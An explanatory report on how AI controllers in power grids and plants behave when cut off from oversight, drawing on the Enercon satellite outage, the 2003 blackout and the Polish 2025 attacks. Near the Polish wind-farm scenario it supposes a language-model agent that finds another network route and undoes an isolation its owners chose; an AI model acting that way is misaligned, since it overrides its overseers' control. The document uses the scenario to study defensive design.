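# AI control of power grids and industrial plants when cut off from central oversight

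## How power grids and industrial plants are controlled, and what AI does in them

Power grids, factories and waterworks have layers of control, from automatic switches that cut off a damaged cable in a fraction of a second to control rooms where people plan the next day's operation. Engineers call the computers and devices that monitor and move physical equipment operational technology (OT), as opposed to office computing. Companies have used statistical models and some machine learning in OT for many years. More recently they have added learned models that operate equipment directly, and assistants built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. An AI controller is any learned system whose output changes physical equipment, whether a narrow model trained for one plant or an agent built on a language model.

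These systems depend on contact with outside people who watch them and outside software that feeds them data, grants them permission or corrects them. An AI controller that loses this contact may keep acting on old information with nobody able to stop it. How much harm it could do depends on what equipment it can move, how fast, and which limits on it still work without the network. Operators have published very little about AI controllers that lost their links, so most of what engineers know comes from conventional controllers that lost theirs, from simulations, and from rules for other kinds of equipment.

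### The layers of control on a wind farm

A wind farm might have fifty turbines, each able to produce 4 megawatts (MW), and one substation that joins them to the grid. The lowest level of its control system is the equipment that monitors or acts on the physical process. Sensors measure wind speed, blade angle, voltage and current. Motors adjust the blade angle, and circuit breakers, which are switches that can interrupt a short circuit, connect the farm to the grid or cut it off.

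Protection relays measure current and voltage and open circuit breakers when they detect a fault. If a cable's insulation fails, the current can jump to many times its normal level and burn out the cable or the transformer behind it. A relay typically detects the fault within one or two cycles of the alternating current, each about 17 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid, and the breaker takes a few more cycles to open. The whole sequence usually takes about a tenth of a second, so it is over before anyone in a control room has read an alarm. The relay needs only its own measurements and a battery in the substation. Some relays on long lines also compare readings with a relay at the far end over a dedicated channel, and engineers normally give those a local method to use if the channel fails.

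Local controllers come next. These devices sit beside the equipment, run fixed logic and keep working without a network. The most common type is the programmable logic controller (PLC). On a wind farm, each turbine has a controller that angles the blades, turns the machine into the wind and shuts it down if the rotor spins too fast. Another controller, at the substation, divides the farm's total output among the turbines to hold a setpoint, or target value, such as 150 MW for the whole farm.

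The local controllers also help to keep the grid's frequency steady, and they have seconds to do it. When generators supply more power than customers use, the frequency rises, and every power station on the grid can measure the rise at its own terminals. A common rule, called droop, ties a station's output to that measurement:

change in output = capacity × (change in frequency ÷ normal frequency) ÷ droop

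With a droop of 5%, a rise from 60 to 60.1 hertz makes the 200 MW farm cut its output by 200 × (0.1 ÷ 60) ÷ 0.05, or about 6.7 MW. (Real controllers ignore very small deviations.) Nobody has to send the farm a message, because the frequency itself carries the information. The rule works less well when the frequency falls, because a wind farm can raise its output only if it was holding some back.

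Operators in a control centre monitor and command distant equipment through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects measurements every few seconds and carries orders back. The farm's owner may run dozens of sites from one control centre hundreds of kilometres away. The grid operator has its own control centre, where software calculates how much each power station should produce. This calculation, called dispatch, runs every five minutes in many markets. Between runs, the grid operator's computers also send small corrections every few seconds to selected power stations. These corrections are nearly as fast as the frequency response inside the farm, but they come from the control centre, so they stop if the link fails.

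| Layer | Its job on the wind farm | Typical time to act | Without an outside network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and breakers | Measure, connect, disconnect | Milliseconds | Work |
| Protection relays | Detect a fault and trip the breaker | Tens of milliseconds | Work, some with a backup method |
| Local controllers | Angle blades, hold a setpoint, respond to frequency | Fractions of a second to seconds | Work, on the last setpoint received |
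| SCADA | Show the farm to the centre and carry orders | Seconds | Screens on the site may work; the remote view and remote commands do not |
| Control centre | Dispatch the farm, plan repairs | Minutes to days | Cannot reach the farm |

When the outside link fails, a conventional wind farm's local automatic controls keep working, but it receives no new instructions. It continues producing to the last setpoint or switches to a value its engineers chose in advance. A factory or gas plant works similarly, with valves and pumps in place of breakers, an emergency shutdown system in place of relays, and a distributed control system that does for one plant roughly what SCADA does for scattered sites.

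The time scales also limit which layers each kind of AI could be used in. A language model that needs a second or more to write an answer is at least ten times too slow to clear a fault, wherever it runs, but it is easily fast enough for dispatch. A small trained model on a computer in the substation can respond in milliseconds, which is fast enough for any layer.

Practice follows that division fairly closely. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published joint guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It sorts AI by the Purdue model, a standard scheme that numbers the layers from 0 to 5. Field devices are level 0, local controllers level 1, SCADA and operators' screens level 2, and systems that supervise a whole site level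 3. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. The agencies found that predictive machine-learning models typically work in levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work in levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the OT network. They write that some modern PLCs, at level 1, run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help to maintain a known safe state. These findings describe common practice, not a full count of deployments or a rule about where AI may be used, and language models have since come closer to the control room than those levels suggest.

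### Four uses of AI

An engineer can tell from a layer number where the software sits, but not how much it can do. To judge that, the engineer needs to know what stands between the model's output and the equipment.

When an AI advises an operator, its output affects the equipment only if a person acts on it. On the wind farm, a model might forecast tomorrow's wind or warn that a gearbox is wearing out, and a human decides what to do. Wrong advice can still be expensive. At a September 2026 press teleconference covered by the trade publication Utility Dive, Tami Wilson, chief financial officer of the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper, said that a one-degree error in a temperature forecast has an effect of about 100 MW, and that emergency power on a bad day can cost up to $100,000 an hour.

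An AI that adjusts setpoints sends its output to a conventional controller. For example, it might lower a wind farm's output target from 150 to 140 MW because it predicts a gust, and the controllers then move the blades as usual, within their normal limits. This protects the machinery from abrupt or impossible commands, but it does much less to protect the grid if 140 MW is the wrong amount of power.

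With direct control, the model itself repeatedly sets the blade angle or the valve opening, replacing the fixed logic that used to do so. The remaining safeguards are relays, emergency shutdown, and any hard limits that engineers have left in the control system.

The fourth use, the language-model agent that calls tools, overlaps with the other three because the word "agent" describes how the software works and indicates little about how directly it acts on the equipment. A user asks for something in plain language, and the model writes a structured request to another program, such as a database or a simulator. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing the next step. An agent whose tools can only read data is an adviser, but the same model becomes an AI controller if it is given a tool that writes setpoints.

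Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, propose dividing the work in grid agents built on language models. The language model interprets the request and plans the work, and a trusted solver does the calculations. A verification gate then checks the result against physical and operating limits before an operator sees it. If the check fails, the system retries a limited number of times or reports that it has no answer. These safeguards are needed because a language model writes a wrong number as fluently as a right one, and its training doesn't make its answers obey the physical laws that govern current in a network.

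The gate checks whether a number is sound. If an AI agent can also act, software called a policy runtime decides whether it may take each action it proposes. Suppose the wind farm's agent proposes to cut output to 120 MW. The runtime intercepts the request before it reaches the SCADA system and compares it with written rules on which agents may change setpoints, by how much, and when a cut is large enough to need a person's approval. The runtime then allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a human, and records the outcome.

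A company could write the same rules into the agent's instructions, but a language model can misinterpret or fail to follow them. The policy runtime is separate software, so the model cannot override its refusals. This holds only if every path from the agent to the equipment runs through the runtime, because an agent with a second login to the SCADA system can bypass it. A runtime that checks permissions also does not check physical conditions unless someone adds that check. For example, 120 MW may be within the agent's permitted range but still be a bad choice when a neighbouring power station has just failed.

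### What operators were running in late 2026

Nobody has a full count of the AI systems used in power grids and industrial plants. In September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, and said that the real extent of AI in their operations "remains unclear", Utility Dive reported. Figures for the whole industry deserve some suspicion when even a regulator with legal powers over the companies does not know. The public record does show the general pattern, though much of it comes from vendors.

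Advising operators is by far the most common use of AI on the grid. ERCOT, which operates the Texas grid, describes machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as decision support that gives its operators recommendations in real time. EPRI (2026), the research institute of the US electricity industry, offers a tool called aLLarMa that answers plain-English questions about control-room alarms. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a similar assistant at a national laboratory as a way to guide operators and relieve them of repetitive tasks.

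The most developed example is at CAISO, California's grid operator, which began with a pilot. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, described a prototype that would use a language model to help check requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. That system is now in daily use, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system, so these figures come from the supplier. CAISO receives more than 500 new requests a day for generators and 200 for transmission equipment across much of the western United States, and reviewing a day's requests takes analysts around 40 hours combined. Overnight, a group of software agents analyses more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes. One agent writes the report, another answers questions about operating procedures,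 and a third watches critical outages and raises alerts. OATI calls some of its agents autonomous because events can trigger them without a human prompt. The agents don't operate grid equipment, and human reviewers make the decisions after seeing the evidence.

Language-model agents now work in live grid operations as advisers. Laboratories are building agents with better tools, also as advisers. Argonne National Laboratory calls its GridMind system a "co-pilot" for power system operators. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has designed agents that, according to Khuhro, call conventional grid solvers, look for overloaded lines, and rerun the reliability analysis on any action they recommend.

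US government funding is going mostly the same way. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to apply AI to science and energy, is funding tools for grid operation, connection studies and real-time operator support. PNNL (2026) describes one part, a proposed national AI platform for operators, which nine laboratories would build under the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Other federal work concerns analysis and defence. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that department officials credit AI with helping to find weak points in the grid. Government researchers will also evaluate agents that help to secure grids and water systems against attack, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research*.

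Setpoint adjustment is rarer. The closest example on the grid is software from the company Emerald AI that manages the electricity demand of data centres. When a utility asks for less load, the software turns the request into power targets that the data centre can meet by slowing some computing jobs or moving them elsewhere. The two sides agree on the limits beforehand, and Emerald AI told Utility Dive that it does not directly control either party's operations. In a British test the software cut a computing load by more than a third in under a minute, and in Oregon it cut one by 20% in simulated weather emergencies. Silicon Valley Power, a utility about to try the software, also insists on full control of the breaker that feeds the data centre if the customer wants a faster connection and more capacity, so that it has a switch that does not depend on the software. In industry, the Japanese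 automation company Yokogawa announced in September 2025 that it and a Kyoto brewer had tested a fermentation temperature schedule guided by AI.

AI directly controls equipment in some industrial facilities, and the best-documented cases are in process plants. At ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Japan, an AI operates two valves. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, engineers built a simulator from the plant's own data and trained the model on it by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. They then checked its control actions against plant data and their own knowledge of the process before letting it control the equipment. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a revised model took over in April 2022 and ran the valves through the following year, and it now treats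 the arrangement as ordinary operation.

A larger installation followed in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports the companies' announcement that several coordinated AI agents directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. These agents are reinforcement-learning models, not language models. Yokogawa introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. The companies report savings in energy and chemicals and a marked fall in manual intervention by operators. Less intervention is a benefit while everything works, but it also means operators have less hands-on contact with the process.

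Nuclear and fusion work is at an earlier stage. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a partnership between Microsoft and the Energy Department that uses AI to automate reactor control at national laboratories. POWER Magazine reports that Google DeepMind, Commonwealth Fusion Systems and others are using AI to tune fusion plasmas in real time.

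None of these accounts describes a language-model agent that acts on equipment by itself. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) places most industrial agents in the first phase of development, where they monitor conditions and notify people. It describes an agent that rewrites control logic in real time without a human as a longer-term prospect. Krans and Idzikowski work for a firm that builds control systems, so they seem to have little reason to understate the technology. *Market Insight*, a report by the consultancy Verdantix, gives a similar view of the grid, with fast adoption in forecasting and planning but limited adoption in real-time autonomous control. Still, the line between advising and acting may be less clear than the published cases suggest. Krans and Idzikowski also observe engineers and operators trying out AI tools on the factory floor, often without clear rules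 on how those tools may interact with critical systems. Santee Cooper plans to have agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously but declined to tell Utility Dive which ones.

### How authority moves from the site to the cloud

In a conventional wind farm, the logic that moves the blades sits in a cabinet in each turbine. The control centre can change the setpoint, but the means of carrying it out and the limits on it are on site. AI can change this arrangement without anyone moving equipment, because three things that used to be in the cabinet may now be elsewhere.

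The first is the model, which a vendor may run in a data centre, sending back the results, because a large model needs more computing power than a turbine controller has. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and advises owners to ask whether a vendor's product can run on site or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. It also warns that AI in a cloud-based SCADA system may add delay. If a remote model picks the wind farm's setpoint every minute, a decision the farm's own controller could once have made from local readings now depends on a telecommunications line and another company's servers.

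Owners can choose where their AI software runs. Khuhro writes that OATI runs its software, including CAISO's agents, only in OATI's own data centres. Some of EPRI's applications can instead run inside a utility, on open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download), when no outside connection is acceptable. The alarm assistant in Choi's slides also runs on the premises. Krans and Idzikowski write that local hosting cuts delay and keeps sensitive data inside the plant, but can cost more and is harder to manage, while the cloud offers flexible computing power that suits training and experiments.

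CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access back in. An AI that only advises operators fits this design well, since a person can read its output on a separate screen. A remote AI controller conflicts with the design because it must send commands back into the plant, and each return path can fail or be used by an intruder.

Permissions can also depend on a central server, where a policy runtime in the substation may look up its rules or confirm the agent's identity. Centralising this lets an administrator change a rule once for fifty sites. The agencies also want owners to log what goes into and comes out of an AI system, under an identity distinct from any human user's, and a company with many plants will often collect those logs in one place. An engineer at the substation may then be unable to see what the AI did an hour ago, or why.

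An AI system's model, permissions and records can be kept in different places. A wind farm could keep a small model on its own computer, with a fast connection to the turbines, while a data centre in another country holds the permissions to use the model and the records of what it has done. The AI would still look entirely local on a diagram of the site.

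## What it means for a controller to be cut off from oversight

"Offline" is too vague a word for the problem, because an AI controller that keeps its model, permissions and records in three different places can lose access to any one of them and still have the other two. Disconnection means losing one or more of the links through which people or software watch a controller, command it, permit its actions, correct it or supply it with data. An AI controller has six such links.

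| Link | What it carries | On the wind farm, if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| View | Measurements, alarms and records, going out | Nobody outside can see what the farm is doing |
| Command | Setpoints and orders, coming in | The grid operator cannot lower the farm's output |
| Permission | Approvals and renewals, coming in | A policy runtime that asks a central server gets no answer |
| Revocation | Withdrawals of permission, coming in | An administrator cannot take back the agent's right to act |
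| Remote model | Readings going out, decisions coming back | A model in a vendor's data centre cannot choose the next setpoint |
| Outside data | Forecasts, prices and news of other power stations, coming in | Decisions rest on the last values received |

The table sorts links by function because one fibre-optic cable may carry all six links, and two separate cables may carry copies of the same link. A conventional wind farm depends mainly on the view and command links.

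Someone outside can restrain the farm through either a command or a revocation. A command to produce 120 MW changes only what the farm does now. An agent that still has permission to choose setpoints can obey the command and pick 160 MW a minute later, whereas revocation removes its permission to make that second choice.

A link has failed once its messages arrive too late to be useful. The grid operator's computers send small corrections every few seconds, so a thirty-second delay makes them useless, but the same delay does no harm to a forecast of tomorrow's wind. A congested network can therefore cause some of a controller's links to fail while the rest still work.

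### One link fails and another holds

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disconnected tens of thousands of modems from KA-SAT, a satellite network that provides internet access across Europe. As a result, the German manufacturer Enercon could no longer remotely monitor or control 5,800 of its wind turbines, which had a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022).

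The turbines kept running during the outage. In a notice that the trade site Evwind published, Enercon told owners that the machines would operate in automatic mode and could regulate themselves. The outage affected only the channel to Enercon's service department, which could no longer monitor or command the turbines. Grid operators still had full access and could order the same turbines to cut their output.

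The problems caused by the lost link built up slowly. When a fault stopped a turbine, Enercon could no longer reset it remotely and had to send a team to the site. If each turbine needed one such reset every two months, 5,800 turbines would require about 97 site visits a day. Enercon also asked owners to report any irregularities, to make up for the missing alarms. By 19 April, after nearly eight weeks, most turbines had been reconnected (Evwind, *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*). The German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the cyber attack* (2022), which blamed Russia, also mentioned disrupted maintenance in the German wind industry.

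A link can also fail in one direction. Suppose the grid operator orders a wind farm to reduce its output from 150 to 140 MW and hears nothing back. Either the order never arrived or the confirmation got lost, and the operator can't tell which. Repeating the order is safe if it states the target output, because a farm that receives "hold 140 MW" three times still holds 140. If the order was "reduce by 10 MW", three copies bring the farm down to 120. If reports get out but orders don't get in, the operator can see the farm doing the wrong thing but can't stop it remotely.

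### Operators who did not know they had lost their alarms

Unlike the operators at Enercon and the grid companies, those at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, did not know what had failed on 14 August 2003. Their case is the best-documented example of an unnoticed disconnection, and it preceded a blackout that affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an alarm. It displayed no error. Operators rely on alarms because nobody can watch thousands of readings at once, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm software failed. The system moved everything, including the stalled alarm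 software, to a backup server, which failed thirteen minutes later.

The servers automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. The computer staff had not told the control room about the failures, and they did not check with the operators after the restart. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, an operator told them that the alarms were not working, which was the first they knew of it.

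FirstEnergy's system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to the regional coordinator and to a neighbouring company, American Electric Power (AEP). Both therefore had a better view of FirstEnergy's grid than its own operators did. At 14:32 AEP phoned to ask about a high-voltage line that had briefly switched off and on again. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major lines touched overgrown trees and failed.

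Some of the control room's displays were also misleading. For part of the afternoon, the pens on several paper charts drew a flat line at the last valid measurement while the paper kept moving, which made the grid look steady. The investigators found no sign that any operator noticed the problem.

FirstEnergy also lost a command function that day. The software that automatically adjusted its power plants stopped twice, for about 27 minutes in total, but the task force found no apparent effect on the blackout. The unnoticed loss of alarms did much more harm because it left the operators unaware that they needed to act. The trees, which should not have been there, were also a cause.

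FirstEnergy's failure in Ohio occurred between the data and the people at the control centre, while the local equipment stayed connected. A view link therefore has to include everything from the sensor to a person's attention, and an engineer who tests only the cable will miss failures like this one.

The usual way to detect a lost link is a heartbeat, a short message that one end sends at fixed intervals. If the wind farm sends one every two seconds and the control centre treats three missed messages as a failure, the centre can detect a lost link within about six seconds. But a heartbeat tests only the parts it passes through. A heartbeat from FirstEnergy's restarted server would have shown only that the computer was running. A better test would send a dummy alarm through the whole system every few minutes and warn the operators, by some separate means, if it failed to appear on their screens.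 The task force noted that an alarm system can include a warning of its own failure, which FirstEnergy's lacked.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

The Polish attacks involved two different failures on the same day. The operator lost contact with controllers at the wind and solar farms, but those controllers kept working. At a heat and power plant, attackers stopped the controllers.

The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national teams for responding to computer incidents, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms during a spell of snow and low temperatures. Each farm feeds power into the grid through an unstaffed substation. A device there, the remote terminal unit, sends measurements to the company that runs the local grid (the distribution system operator) and receives its commands. The attackers damaged these units, so the distribution operators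 could no longer see or control the farms, but the farms kept generating power.

By the definition above, the farms lost view and command. They had no remote model to lose, and the logic that ran the turbines and panels did not need outside approval. Substations of this kind typically have a backup link over the mobile network, but it offered little help because both links need a working terminal unit at the substation. Counting connections therefore overestimates how many independent links a site has.

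It is encouraging that the farms kept generating, but their design was only part of the reason. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well. In two cases they disabled protection relays, and in some cases they damaged the on-site computer that displays the substation's condition. A relay can work without a network, but not after an intruder has deleted the files it needs. The grid also had enough spare power that losing all 30 farms would not have threatened the stability of the Polish system at the time.

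The attackers also tried to destroy data at a large heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million people, but security software blocked them. A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened there and published its findings in August 2026 in *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

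At about seven in the morning, PLCs at the smaller plant went into stop mode and no longer ran their control programs. The steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water shut down. According to the plant's staff, the attackers had also set a password that prevented anyone from restarting the PLCs or changing their logic. The staff wiped the PLCs and reloaded the control programs from backups quickly enough that no customer lost heat or electricity.

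The plant's staff had lost command of their own controllers even though the network was up, because someone else had taken control. That counts as disconnection, but the turbine stopped because its control logic was no longer running, not because the staff were cut off. Making local controllers self-sufficient prepares a plant for a lost link but does not help against someone who can switch those controllers off, so the plant also needs good backups and people who know how to use them.

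The staff did not realise at first they were under attack. They assumed that contractors doing maintenance that day had made a mistake. CERT Polska treated the case as a possible attack only because it knew about similar events elsewhere. Recovery began at about 7:30, but the attackers remained active in the plant's network until about 10:10.

### The supervisory link as a way in

The attackers reached the smaller plant through the network used to supervise it. The distribution operator ran a private data network over mobile phone masts to exchange measurements and commands with substations and plants. The attackers entered this network from a wind farm substation they had already broken into, and then used it to get into the heat and power plant. The network's settings allowed any device on it to contact any other.

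CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route. It surveyed companies with similar networks and found that the same permissive settings are common in Poland, and it believes they are common abroad too. It advises companies to block devices on such a network from contacting each other and to allow only necessary traffic. Plant operators who cannot control how the network is set up should trust it no more than the internet.

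The attack on KA-SAT, Viasat's satellite network, followed a similar pattern. The company's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that an intruder got into the part of the network that staff used to manage customers' modems. The management link was working as designed, and the intruder used it to send genuine commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data the modems needed to connect, and large numbers of them across Europe dropped off the network within about 45 minutes.

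This complicates any plan to make AI safer by keeping it in constant contact with its supervisors. An attacker who takes over a link used to revoke an agent's permissions at fifty wind farms, or to replace its model, can do a great deal of damage. If the smaller Polish plant had closed its connection to the private network on 17 December, the day before the attackers first appeared there, it would have blocked the path they used. It would also have cut itself off from the distribution operator, as the attackers later did to the 30 farms. A narrower link is often better than either a full connection or none. If the operator only needs to read the plant's output and send it a target between two agreed values, the link should carry those messages and reject everything else.

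### Air gaps and planned isolation

An air gap is a permanent separation in which no network connects the equipment to anything outside, so the failure of a satellite or phone network does not affect the equipment. Its supervisors work on site, and an AI controller there would need its model, permissions and records on site too. People can still bring in files on memory sticks, which can carry malicious software.

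In planned isolation, an owner chooses to cut the outside connections of equipment that can run without them. The controller may be unable to distinguish this from an accident, since the same messages stop arriving. Unlike in an accident, people know in advance that the cut is coming, which links it will affect and who will do the network's tasks by hand.

Governments have begun to ask for this ability. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025) asks operators of critical infrastructure to be able to isolate their vital OT for three months while keeping critical services running. It warns that staff will probably have to complete by hand any automated process that crosses the isolation boundary. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also gives a figure of up to three months. The American version, which Cybersecurity Dive quotes, tells operators to plan for isolated operation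 "for weeks to months". It also tells them to make two assumptions about a conflict, both of which fit the Polish case fairly well: their phone, internet and vendor connections will be unreliable, and intruders will already have some access to the OT network.

Three months is a demanding target, and the Australian agency accepts that operators may struggle to reach complete isolation at first. The advice is voluntary, at least in the United States, but the law firm Crowell & Moring calls it a federal baseline that companies will find hard to ignore after an incident, in *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*.

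In July 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), CISA and other partners published more detailed guidance that distinguishes physical separation from isolation, two ideas that people often confuse. Physical separation means that vital equipment shares no active infrastructure, such as network switches or servers, with anything less important. Isolation means the ability to disconnect and keep operating. Physical separation makes isolation possible, but a plant with its own switches and servers may still be unable to run for a week without head office.

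The agencies illustrate a gradual plan with a fictitious transmission company. The company first blocks staff from connecting to the OT from home, then from its own offices. Next it cuts every connection between OT and non-OT systems, then the less important connections to other OT networks. Finally, it isolates the vital equipment completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each step.

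CISA and its partners found in 2025 that language models in industry typically run on business networks, outside the OT network. The third step would therefore cut most of them off, while small models inside the OT network would keep working. A plant that had come to rely on a language model for advice would lose that advice just as the crisis worsened and its staff took on extra manual work.

The guidance also warns about dependencies that nobody notices until they fail. An isolated plant may still need an outside server to confirm who is logging in, to translate a device's name into a network address or to set the clocks. Digital certificates, which devices use to prove their identity, can also expire during the isolation. A certificate with 60 days left will expire before a 90-day isolation ends, and staff may have forgotten that certificates expire if the plant normally renews them automatically.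 An ordinary computer clock can drift by a second or two a day, so after three months the clocks on two machines might differ by several minutes. This makes the machines' records hard to compare and could affect any permission with an expiry time.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends periodic tests that isolate all the vital systems together. Isolating one system at a time can miss its dependence on another that is still connected. Operators should also check during the isolation that nobody has reconnected anything.

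The advice suits a factory better than a wind farm because a factory has its staff and equipment in one place and can draw a boundary around them. A company with unstaffed wind farms across a country must reach them remotely, and the agencies accept that it may be impossible to isolate every site completely. They suggest dedicated fibres where available and strong encryption elsewhere, and they tell operators to treat any link from a telecommunications company as potentially hostile.

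IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, and its part 4-2 covers individual components. CIP's *iec62443-4-2-FR-5*, a list by an open-source project that builds industrial software, includes "island mode" as an optional addition to the rules for devices that guard a network boundary. Island mode lets a device block all communication across the boundary on demand. The next item, "fail close", requires the device to block all communication if its own protection breaks down. This keeps intruders out when a firewall fails, but every such failure also disconnects the network behind it.

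The name "island mode" is confusing because power engineers use "island" for a part of the grid that runs electrically separate from the rest. A wind farm in IEC 62443's island mode can still send 150 MW to its customers. Island mode also covers only the blocking of messages, so a device can fully meet the requirement while the plant behind it stops for lack of a login server.

### An AI agent at a Polish wind farm

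Suppose one of the wind farms attacked on 29 December had fifty turbines and a capacity of 200 MW. Suppose also that a language-model agent had replaced the fixed logic in its substation controller. The agent chooses the farm's total output and divides it among the turbines. Each turbine still has its own conventional controller, and the protection relays are unchanged. The model runs in a vendor's data centre. A policy runtime on the site checks each action with a server at the owner's head office, and a weather service supplies forecasts.

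The attackers damage the terminal unit, as they did in the real attack, and the distribution operator can no longer monitor or command the farm. They also erase the substation firewall's settings, as they did at every farm where CERT Polska analysed the device. Those farms ran on fixed logic, and erasing the settings did not interrupt generation. If an agent controls the farm, the firewall may be the farm's only connection to the data centre, the head office and the weather service, in which case it loses all six links within minutes. The turbines can still turn, but nothing on site can determine how much power they should produce unless the engineers have provided a substitute, such as a simple rule or a smaller local model.

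The outcome could be worse if fewer links failed. Suppose the vendor had installed its own satellite connection, so that the model stayed available during the attack, and the policy runtime kept a copy of its rules on site. The agent could then move the farm's output anywhere its rules allow, perhaps between 0 and 200 MW, while the distribution operator could not see its reasons or send it a new target. Six links that can each be working or broken give 64 combinations. At least one link is broken in 63 of them, and engineers who plan only for the failure of all six have covered one of the 63.

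View also becomes more important when a language-model agent runs the farm. When the operator lost sight of a farm with fixed logic, its engineers could still estimate fairly well what the farm was doing from the last setpoint, the programmed response and the wind. They cannot predict a language-model agent nearly as well, particularly one that reacts to forecasts and prices they haven't seen. They might measure the power arriving at their end of the line, as AEP did in Ohio, and learn how much the farm was producing, but they still wouldn't know what the agent would do next.

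The operator's only remaining control would be to open a circuit breaker at its own substation, which would disconnect the whole farm. If the farm was producing 150 MW and the operator wanted 140, it would have to lose all 150 MW to remove the extra 10. On a cold day with little power to spare, it might reasonably decide to leave the farm connected.

When the link to the control centre fails, fixed logic carries on or changes to a preset value, but a language-model agent with network tools and instructions to keep the farm in contact might look for another route, such as an engineer's maintenance connection. That would be useful if a storm had broken the link. If the owner had cut it on purpose to keep an attacker out, the agent would be undoing the isolation. The agent might have no reliable way to tell the two situations apart, so the safest remedy is probably to give it no tools that can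 open a connection.

Agents also need more careful record-keeping than fixed logic. Engineers can work out what fixed logic did from its program and the measurements, but to explain an agent's decision they need to know what data it received, which version of the model was running and what it proposed. If this record is only sent out over the view link, it stops when the link fails, and if it is only kept on site, an attacker or the staff can erase it. At the smaller Polish plant, the staff lost the controllers' logs when they reset the devices to get the turbine running again.

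How far these points apply depends on the kind of AI. A small trained model that ran on the substation's own computer, used only the farm's sensors and worked under locally stored rules would add almost no new links. In the attack of 29 December, it would have lost the same two links as the fixed logic.

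## How well AI controllers act without supervision or fresh data

A small model on the substation's computer would have kept running through the Polish attack, but it might not have kept making good decisions. During a cut, its readings and forecasts can go missing or out of date. The plant can also change until it no longer behaves as it did in the training data, which engineers call drift. If the controller normally uses a large model in a data centre, a smaller one on site may have to take over. While the links work, people can make up for these problems by overriding a bad setpoint or retraining the model, but during a cut a bad decision stays in effect until something on site catches it.

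### Missing and out-of-date readings

Suppose the wind farm's agent receives a forecast of steady wind at noon, and the link to the weather service fails five minutes later. If the software keeps supplying the noon forecast without its age, the agent cannot distinguish steady weather from a failed link at six o'clock. FirstEnergy's operators had the same problem with charts that drew a flat line at the last valid measurement. The usual remedy is to timestamp every value and reject any that is too old.

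The software also needs a rule for what to do next. *Disconnected but resilient* (Meyer and Larmanjat, 2026), a Google Cloud article, says an agent should recognise when a sensor has stopped sending data and not invent new instructions. This matters most for language models, because they write wrong numbers so fluently. A second source of data helps if the agent uses it, and the Claude models tested in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) usually did.

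Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, measured how much harm poor data can do. They simulated a transmission grid with 36 substations, 59 lines and a large energy store. Their controllers received one of three versions of customers' demand: an uncorrected forecast, the same forecast corrected with noisy measurements, or the true demand. The uncorrected forecast resembles what a controller would have if its demand readings stopped arriving. A run could last 3,000 five-minute steps, a little over ten days, but ended early if the grid could no longer balance supply and demand, the network broke apart, or the store reached its limits.

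A simple rule that matched generation to demand at each step lasted an average of 679 steps, or 57 hours, on the uncorrected forecast, 1,627 steps on the corrected forecast and 2,106 on the true demand. Poor data therefore shortened its running time by about two-thirds. The rule also did not account for how full the store was, a flaw that better data could not fix. When it was given the true demand and changed to steer the store gently towards half full, it completed all five runs.

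Hu and colleagues also trained five controllers by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for keeping the store near the middle. These controllers completed every run, even on the uncorrected forecast. The researchers then made demand swing 40% further from its normal level than it had in training. The controllers still completed 45 of 50 runs on the uncorrected forecast, compared with 48 on the corrected one and 49 on the true demand.

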